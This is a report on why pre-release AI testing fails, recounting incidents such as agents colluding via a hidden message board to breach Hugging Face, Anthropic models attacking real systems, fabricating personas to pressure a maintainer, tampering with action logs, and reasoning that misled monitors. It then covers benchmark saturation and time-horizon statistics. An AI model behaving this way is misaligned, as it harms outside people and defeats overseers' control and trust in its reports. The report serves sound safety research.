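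The behaviour had started about two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May left a note asking for a file it needed. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and some of the unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents overloaded and crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages. It restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

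The people leading the response in July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

A thorough test of a finished model would not have prevented the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which had no release date and so no final pre-release review. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but without its usual safeguards against being used for hacking.

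The attack also depended on large numbers of agents. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which would have been pointless for an agent working alone. A few refused to take part and left. A tester who ran one copy of the model at a time could have measured how often it tried to cheat, but would not have seen hundreds of copies dividing up the work.

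Product safeguards would have made the problem harder to find. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Suppose a model broke into infrastructure in 1% of runs without these safeguards and 0.01% with them. A test of 520 runs with the safeguards on would have a 95% chance of finding no break-ins. That result would be fair evidence about ChatGPT, but it would reveal little about how the same model behaves in a research cluster.

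The tasks made cheating more likely. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow.

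Checks during training might have caught the problem. OpenAI later found in its records that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply over one training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had also earned rewards for solving tasks by probing systems they should have left alone, which taught them to do it more. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not been running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the attack, so the estimate is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than that it would catch a new kind of failure. METR did not examine the training runs or OpenAI's response, so the evidence on both comes from OpenAI alone.

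### Tests that reached real targets

Anthropic searched its own records because of the news about Hugging Face, and eventually found the four break-ins mentioned earlier. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into systems unrelated to the exercise.

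All four incidents happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The tests were designed to measure hacking skill, and nobody noticed at the time what the models had done to real systems.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the three incidents known at that point as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated, and Anthropic mostly accepted these statements as sincere.

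In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and given it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model was reckless in pursuing its task and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning.

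In the July account, Anthropic had also cautiously taken one run as a sign that newer models behaved better, because the research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time, so the original run was unusual.

Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving someone. At that rate, three independent runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one example. The rule of three is no help here, because Anthropic needed someone to think of the scenario, not thousands more trials. The 82% figure probably overstates how often this would happen elsewhere,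 because the AI system running the test actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also treated the situation as fake in some way, this time correctly.

Anthropic did have one faint warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on a set of tasks designed to teach it to respect limits. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Staff found that version much easier to use, so Anthropic released it, a decision the company now considers a mistake. As with GPT-4o, the developer gave more weight to people's clear preference for a model than to weak evidence that something was wrong with it.

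In AISI's incident, by contrast, the testers had deliberately turned on internet access to see what models could do with the resources a human attacker would have. They had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

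In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that the model had sometimes come close to causing it and that people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

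### Why the checks failed

These cases have several causes in common, but not always the same ones.

| Cause | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's incidents | AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had turned the possible failure into a test | Yes. Staff had discussed sycophancy, but no release test measured it | Yes. OpenAI did not expect separate agents to organise themselves | Yes. No exercise had mixed signals and no permitted solution | Yes. AISI did not expect agents to target real people |
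| Test conditions differed from ordinary use | Yes. The tests did not focus on personal advice | Yes. Safeguards were off and many tasks were impossible | Yes. Safeguards were off and the instructions were wrong about internet access | Yes. Filters were off and internet access was open |
| The failure came from many agents or a whole system | Partly. Changes that looked good separately combined badly | Yes. Hundreds of agents worked together | Partly. Each model acted alone, but a faulty set-up gave it access | Partly. Some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind |
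| The harm arose before release | No | Yes | Yes | It arose during testing, with no known harm |
| Something changed after the check | Partly. People were using ChatGPT in new ways | Yes. Agents got round the repairs within days | Not a clear cause | Yes. Models improved after AISI had accepted the risk |

The second row covers two opposite problems. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o missed a situation that was common in ordinary use, so they made the update look safer than it was. The hacking tests put models in situations that most users will never create. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has found no clear sign of anything similar outside testing. But developers run models without the usual safeguards, on hard tasks and for long periods, so the results matter for research and internal deployment even if they exaggerate the danger to the public.

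The fourth row shows a limit of checking models at release. If a model can do harm during testing, the test itself is risky. Testers then need evidence that the test environment is secure before they know how dangerous the model is.

Running ten times as many of the same tests would not have removed any of these causes. Larger samples help testers find rare failures in situations they have already thought of, but they do little to reveal failures in situations nobody included or in a system that changes after testing.

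### What a clean result assumes

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart described these limits early on, in two papers from November 2024. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but cannot establish an upper limit, and that they cannot reliably assess the risks from AI systems acting on their own. *Declare and Justify* says that testers assume they have considered all the important threats, chosen tasks that are good substitutes for the real danger, and drawn out the model's full abilities. It argues that regulators should make developers state and defend these assumptions.

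The later cases add more conditions. A clean result on a finished model is good evidence about a new use only if the model will run with similar safeguards and one copy working alone behaves much like many copies that can communicate. The test environment must also work as its designers believe it does, someone must look at what the model did as well as its score, and nothing important can have changed since the test.

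Even when a test does bring out a bad behaviour, the developer may not prevent the harm. The chance of preventing it is roughly

*b* × *n* × *a*,

where *b* is the chance that the test brings out the behaviour, *n* is the chance that someone then recognises it as a problem, and *a* is the chance that people with enough authority act on it in time. If each is 80%, the developer prevents the harm only 51% of the time. Perfect tests, with *b* at 100%, would raise this to 64%.

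These numbers are invented, but the cases suggest that *n* and *a* deserve as much attention as *b*. GPT-4o's expert testers sensed a problem, but OpenAI released the update anyway. OpenAI's training runs produced the secret messages in May and a team noticed them, but the people who later needed to know did not hear about them. Anthropic's hacking tests produced break-ins that nobody recognised for up to seven months. In all three cases, the company had some evidence of the failure before it understood what that evidence meant. This is much easier to see afterwards, because developers produce enormous numbers of transcripts and most odd results turn out to be harmless.

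### Finding failures that nobody predicted

Checks before release do catch some surprises. Nobody had predicted GPT-4o's voice imitation or the "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E's filters, but testers found both. Open-ended testing also partly succeeded with the GPT-4o update, since the impressions of experts who simply talked to the model were more accurate than the automated test results. OpenAI later promised to give such impressions more weight and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

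Some failures that seem new are worse versions of known faults. Before its models broke into real systems, Anthropic had reported milder versions of the same faults. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' passwords and other credentials. Anthropic therefore does not regard the break-ins as a new kind of misalignment, although they were more severe than anything it had reported before. Testers who find a mild fault could ask what it would lead to if the model had more time, better tools or an impossible task, which is easier than imagining an entirely new danger.

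Automated audits let developers try many more situations. In Anthropic's system, one AI model invents a scenario, plays the people and computer systems in it, and adjusts its approach to the tested model's responses. Another model can then grade the transcript. Anthropic uses this system on every model it publishes a system card for, and has released a version called Petri for others to use.

After the break-ins, Anthropic used the system to create several new scenarios. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lay outside the permitted area. In another, the model could not finish an ordinary software task without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

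| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to get out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models mostly did better, but a good result in one scenario was a poor predictor of the result in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, had one of the lowest rates of severely harmful behavior in those exercises.

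Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions. None of the eight models in the table attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect at least one kind of dangerous model, which makes the clean results more convincing. But each model was reading notes planted for the test, not working alongside a thousand other agents, so the results are weaker evidence of how a large group would behave.

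All of these scenarios came after the incidents. Anthropic had used its automated auditor on Mythos 5 before release, but the auditor did not flag misalignment this severe. An AI auditor can explore many variations of a situation, but it still needs a person or a model to suggest where to start. Anthropic is now adding scenarios with impossible tasks, several agents and runs of thousands of steps, but it expects that other gaps remain.

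Tests based on real conversations depend less on testers guessing what could go wrong. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply, so that it can check the new replies for problems. In December 2025 it gave the example of GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Few testers would have thought to look for that. A similar test might have caught the flattery in April 2025, since users were already asking for personal advice. It could not have revealed the cooperation between agents at OpenAI, because agents don't work with each other in ordinary chats.

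Developers can also search training and testing records for behaviour that no test was measuring, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their incidents. But these records are not always reliable. METR found that agents had tampered with the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out having missed better-hidden ones.

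A model's written reasoning can also mislead the software that reads the records. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

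## Why does testing concentrate on what is easy to test?

A developer can measure in an afternoon how many hacking tasks a model completes, but finding out whether people become emotionally dependent on the model takes months. This is partly why checks before release include many tests of hacking and few that could detect dependence. Developers and governments also chose to focus on some risks because of how many people those risks could kill.

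### What the checks cover

Brundage and colleagues surveyed how outsiders were assessing frontier models at the end of 2025. Assessors with access to non-public information mostly measured what models could do and, increasingly, how they tended to behave. These assessors concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception, and paid much less attention to how companies govern risk. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment that explicitly covered a company's safety culture. Because much of this work is confidential, they relied partly on their own experience and gave no percentages.

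Published documents have similar gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored the reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant no information on the subject, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned working conditions.

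The comparison with outsiders is somewhat unfair, because the researchers searched for outside studies on these seven subjects. Developers may also have run tests that they did not publish. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Almost all leading developers publish scores for ability, while few publish benchmark results on subjects such as fairness and safety.

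The best-known benchmarks barely test for severe risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. More than 100,000 concerned a model's tendency to make things up. Only 31 concerned offensive hacking, 17 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none evading human oversight. However, most of the questions came from a general knowledge exam, and the study left out the specialised tests that developers use for hacking and weapons. It is therefore weak evidence about how much testing for those dangers takes place.

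Developers also tend to test the model more than the product built on it. Only four of 30 AI agents had their own system card, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, even though an agent's tools and memory affect its safety. *Position* (2026) checked the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators and found sections on child safety only for OpenAI's Sora models.

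Some developers now cover much more than they used to. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counted six pages of assessment in the June 2024 system card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, including an analysis by a psychologist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that a 122-page card for two earlier Claude models had 36 pages on frontier risks, 29 on alignment, about ten on other safety tests and two on external evaluations. Alignment is hard to test, so Anthropic did not simply choose the easiest subjects.

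### Five risks compared

The table compares five risks by what would count as a result and roughly how long it would take to get one.

| Risk | What would count as a result | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a request it should refuse | The share of several hundred harmful requests that it answers | Minutes to hours with automatic grading |
| The model can hack into computers | The share of tasks in which it retrieves a secret string | Hours to days |
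| Users gradually become emotionally dependent | Users find it harder to stop, or see friends less, than similar people without the model | Months |
| AI changes a whole society | A change, for example in trust in news, that researchers can attribute to AI | Years |
| The model has hidden aims | The model pursues a forbidden goal when it does not recognise a test | Minutes if testers are lucky, but no length of search can rule it out |

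Hacking tasks are convenient for testing because a program can check the answer, such as a secret string the model has to find. But a program that checks only the string would not detect that the model had broken into a real company to get it. Developers often report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a set number of attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one developer that allowed 12 attempts.

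To measure dependence, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) suggests recording how long users take to end a session, how often they return, and how their time with AI compares with their time with other people. Lonely people may already use chatbots more, so researchers would also need to assign people at random to use the model or not. If major releases are about 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimated, a six-month study would probably end after the developer had released the next model.

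Effects across a society are even harder to measure, because almost everyone may be affected, leaving researchers no unaffected group for comparison. Hidden aims are hard to find because a model could behave well whenever it recognises a test. A method that detects an aim researchers planted might also miss one that arose by accident.

### Cheap grading and simple numbers

If a test produces 10,000 answers and a person needs five minutes to grade each, grading takes 833 hours. Grading the same test at 12 checkpoints would take five people a year, while a program could do it in minutes. Developers can therefore run automatically graded tests on every version of a model, but may run tests that need human graders only once or not at all.

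Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that offensive content gets more attention than other subjects partly because it is easier to define and measure, while the others are "fairly nebulous". According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), automated tests poorly imitate real misuse, in which a person keeps adjusting their requests.

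Testing for some risks is hard to automate because small changes to a test can alter what it measures. For *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from 19 safety benchmarks and placed them in realistic situations. A person checked a sample and judged that 83% still tested the same harm as the originals. The share was lowest for manipulation, where the danger depends heavily on context.

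A release decision also has to be yes or no. Managers can compare a score with a threshold and defend the decision later, which is much harder with a tester's impression. OpenAI had both scores and testers' impressions for its flattering version of GPT-4o, and it relied on the scores when it decided to release the model.

Outside critics also ask companies to make their risk thresholds measurable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which graded nine AI companies, recommended this to several of them. Measurable thresholds make it harder for a company to reinterpret its own rules, but they may also draw attention away from risks that nobody knows how to measure.

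### Scores that people can compare

Most buyers cannot test a model thoroughly, so they rely on published scores. Investors may fund companies whose models score well, and journalists report which companies are ahead. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Developers that followed the scores invested in a different mix of abilities from the one their customers needed. Because the simulation assumed a mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs, it shows how scores could steer investment but not how strongly they do so in practice.

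Readers may also take a clear score to mean more than it does. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard of safety scores. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not. The sample was small, and people rated their own understanding.

### Developers set the scope

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies largely decide what assessors examine. One person told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulators. Another said that companies focus on toxic language because it could damage their reputation. Williams and Scurrell argue that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready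 to launch, when they should try to find as many failures as possible.

Reporting on environmental impact shows that incentives can matter more than ease of measurement. Developers can estimate how much energy they use to train a model, and several used to publish their estimates, but their reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. One interviewee said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad.

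Laws also affect what companies test. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model. A company that does only what these laws require has little reason to study emotional dependence.

### Failures that testers can imagine

Williams and Scurrell say that red teams inside AI companies consist mostly of adults with technical jobs. A security researcher may recognise a manipulative message at once, while a child may take it for friendliness and an older person with dementia may not understand it. Testers who have never worked with children or people with dementia may not think to try such messages.

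Testers also tend to look for problems in the model itself. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) contrast this with military red teams, which questioned the assumptions behind a plan. They want AI red teams to ask, before anyone builds a system, whether the problem needs AI, and later to study how users, staff and other software could make the system fail. A red team that examined only the model would have missed two causes of the Hugging Face attack: the shared software service and the decision not to stop the test.

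### A high average can hide a severe risk

Suppose a chatbot has 20 known risks. The developer has easy tests for 19 of them, such as insults and bad financial tips, and the chatbot scores 98% on each. The developer has not tested the 20th, whether the chatbot helps people make biological weapons, and it would refuse only 30% of such requests.

| | 19 tested risks together | One untested risk |
|---|---|---|
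| Relevant requests in a year | 19 million | 100 |
| Share handled safely | 98% | 30% |
| Failures | 380,000 | 70 |
| Average damage per failure | $10 | $10 million |
| Expected damage | $3.8 million | $700 million |

The average damage from a weapons failure is $10 million because one failure in 100 leads to an attack that costs $1 billion. The developer can truthfully announce an average score of 98%, although the untested weapons risk accounts for more than 99% of the expected damage. Raising all 19 scores to 99% would prevent only $1.9 million of that damage. Testing the weapons risk and including it would only lower the average to 94.6%, so the developer has to report this severe risk separately.

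An average can also hide weaknesses within a tested risk. Emmerson and colleagues put each question to 18 models in five altered forms. When they counted only the worst answer to each question, the models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop would occur even if a model had no particular weak spot. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, independently in each form, would get all five right only 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points. The worst-case score is still useful if an attacker can keep rewording a request, but neither it nor the average covers a risk that has no test.

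### The case for narrow testing

The risks that get the most attention are often the ones that could do the most damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers' safety frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority cover subjects such as large-scale discrimination. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, also concentrates on national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Future of Life Institute argues that market forces are often enough to deal with routine risks, while rare catastrophes require deliberate foresight. Customers will soon complain if a chatbot is rude, but a company cannot wait for a pandemic to find out whether its model helps people make viruses.

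Weapons tests are not especially easy either, so convenience alone doesn't explain why a company would choose to test for this risk. To assess Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used nine experts in biology and two in chemistry, along with long virology tasks. Anthropic still found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

A precise test for one danger can also be more informative than a vague review of all of them. Suppose 40% of dangerous models are dangerous in one particular way, and a test for that danger flags 90% of those models and 5% of all others. It therefore flags 39% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so a flag makes the odds that a model is dangerous about eight times higher. If a vague review flagged 60% of dangerous models and 50% of safe ones, a flag from it would raise the odds by only a fifth.

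The sharp test is much less useful when it finds nothing. It clears 61% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, so a clean result lowers the odds of danger by only about a third. Narrow testing is therefore a good way to find reasons to stop a release, but a clean result is not proof of general safety.

### Where the defence fails

Market forces do not correct a harm that customers enjoy. Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o when OpenAI tested it with them, and a company can profit from people who find it hard to stop using its chatbot. Such harms can also add up across users. If a chatbot with 500 million weekly users seriously harmed one in 1,000, that would be 500,000 people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants' comments raised both weapons and AI's slow, cumulative effects on healthcare, education and government.

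Outside researchers already study bias and harmful content in more detail than developers do, so developers might reasonably leave such subjects to them. But outsiders usually start after release, concentrate on popular American and Chinese models, and need developers' data to study energy use or working conditions. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) tracked how 13 organisations publicly document their models' effects, and found uneven progress.

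High stakes also cannot explain why assessors neglect company governance. Poor staff decisions can turn a containable failure into a severe one, as OpenAI's response to the early warnings about its hacking tests showed. Some parts of governance are not even hard to test. For example, an assessor could stage a false alarm and time the staff's response.

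## Why does testing become harder as models improve?

In late January 2026, METR enlarged its main test of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. By early March, the best model had passed so much of the test that METR could no longer measure its ability precisely, and by November METR was using a new set of harder tasks. METR had to keep updating its test just to measure the same thing, an example of the treadmill effect.

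Testing becomes harder for four reasons. Models become good enough to pass existing tests. They also gain new abilities that need new tests. Old results stop applying when a model or its use changes. Finally, developers and models adapt to known tests.

These processes affect ability tests and safety tests differently. Ability tests measure what a model can do, while safety tests measure whether it behaves acceptably and whether its safeguards hold.

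| Process | Effect on ability tests | Effect on safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Models complete the hardest tasks, so a score no longer shows the limit of what they can do | Models pass every known case, so testers need many more trials to find the failures that remain |
| New abilities | Testers need tasks for skills that older models lacked | Testers need to check new ways of doing harm |
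| Expiry | Better tools or further training make a model more capable than its old score suggests | A new version, new users or a missing filter changes how often it fails |
| Adaptation | Training on similar tasks raises the score more than the general ability | A model that recognises the test may behave better than it usually does |

### When the best models all pass

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the study of 60 standard tests, defines a test as saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish statistically and are near the highest score anyone can expect. If only the first condition holds, the researchers call the test stagnated. The models may all be failing the same questions, and a better model could still score higher.

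To measure saturation, the researchers took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, *d*, and divided it by the gap's standard error, *e*, which is roughly how much the gap could vary by chance. Their index is

*S* = exp(−(*d*/*e*)²).

The index equals 1 when the top five models tie, and approaches 0 as the gap between the first and fifth becomes too large to be due to chance. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 90%. If the test has 400 questions, the researchers' method gives an *e* of about 9 percentage points and an index of 0.95. With 40,000 questions, *e* is about 2.9 points and the index is 0.61.

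The index was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high, for 29 of the 60 tests, and at least 0.9 for 14. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference could be chance, but the 43% figure is reason to doubt that a new test will last.

The index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation very well, because it treats the best score so far as the highest possible score. Some of the 29 tests may still contain questions that no model can answer.

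Larger tests were less saturated, although this follows partly from the formula, as the example above shows. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Neither did keeping the questions secret, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

Saturation can also be good news, since a model that passes a well-designed test of medical knowledge may have learned the medicine. It causes trouble when a developer uses low scores to argue that its models lack a dangerous ability. Once the scores are high, the developer can no longer make that argument, even if the model still could not do the dangerous thing in real life.

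By mid-2026, AI models were outgrowing the tests of their hacking skills. David Slater, a co-founder of the AI red-teaming company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that his team had dismissed those tests as useless by late 2025. The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026) also quotes a warning in Stanford's AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Slater's company sells an alternative to such tests, but other organisations were replacing them too. In late June, the security lab Irregular launched a benchmark of more realistic attacks, such as breaking into a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI were building others.

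### A ruler that keeps getting too short

The same problem affects METR's test, which measures a model's 50% time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define this as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its time horizon is two hours.

Most tasks behind the first results, published in March 2025, took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). In January 2026, the task set grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that took at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

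Claude Opus 4.6 then scored a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from less than one working day to more than eight. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test was nearly saturated, had few very long tasks, and often relied on guesses of how long those would take a person. Analysts' choices also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

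A measurement this imprecise can mislead even a specialist. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. In November, METR found time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks. That is close to the original forecast, but the change of tasks makes the numbers hard to compare.

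The November results come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in METR's original data from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time had already begun to shorten before METR changed its tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

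New models appear faster than METR can measure them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that some models get results well after release and others never get any.

### How long would a new test last?

A simple calculation shows why the doubling time matters so much to people who build tests. Suppose that the length of task models can handle doubles every *D* months, and that a test's hardest task is *H* times as long as the longest they can handle when work on the test begins. Models will reach that task after log₂(*H*) doublings, so the test lasts about

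*D* × log₂(*H*) months.

If the hardest task is 16 times as long, models reach it after four doublings. The table compares the two doubling times for a test that takes six months to build.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time until models reach the hardest task | 28 months | 14.4 months |
| Time left once the test is ready | 22 months | 8.4 months |
| Share of the time a team must spend building to always have a working test | 27% | 71% |
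| Length of the hardest task needed for 22 months of use | 16 times the starting level | About 220 times the starting level |

With the faster doubling, the doubling time falls by about half, but the test's useful life falls by more than 60% because building the test still takes six months. If the test's hardest task were only three times as long as the tasks models could already do, the test would be out of date before it was finished.

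Making the tasks longer has limited benefit because METR compares models with people, so people have to do the tasks too. A task 16 times as long as 27 hours would take a person 432 hours, or about 11 working weeks, and one 220 times as long would take about three years. If two people each tried ten 432-hour tasks, the work would take 8,640 hours, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person.

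The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that longer tasks are steadily harder for models, and that nothing else about a task matters. It also assumes the test works perfectly until models reach its hardest task. In practice, a test becomes imprecise before then, as METR's did with Opus 4.6.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would change the 14.4 months by at most about six weeks. One plausible kind of error could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If models could already handle tasks 2.3 times as long as METR thought, the test would last about ten months instead of 14.4. ErnestScribbler could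 not check whether METR had used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours. A test made up of tasks in this range would saturate almost all at once. Outside it, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to a straight line, as the time-horizon calculation assumes, but data on very long tasks are scarce.

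### Rarer failures need bigger safety tests

Models do not outgrow safety tests in the same way, because the difficulty of refusing a harmful request does not depend on the length of the task. A model that refuses all 520 prompts in AdvBench may really be safer than one that refuses 400. Testing gets harder because the remaining failures are rarer. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a failure.

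Wider use has a similar effect. If a developer wants no more than 1,000 failures in 10 million conversations, it has to show that the failure rate is below 0.01%. If the number of conversations grows to 100 million and the limit stays at 1,000 failures, the rate has to be below 0.001%, and testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure instead of 30,000.

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent. It has a 1% chance of doing so at least once in a 100-step task and a 39% chance in a 5,000-step task. A developer that tested only short tasks could report an accurate failure rate for them and still badly underestimate the danger of long ones.

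### More abilities, and more ways to combine them

Each new ability gives testers something else to check. A chatbot with no tools cannot delete anyone's files, but once a developer lets it run commands on a user's computer, testers have to check whether it would.

Models can also combine abilities. Ten abilities make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Most pairs will be harmless, but testers have to find the harmful ones. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, combined hacking with messages between agents.

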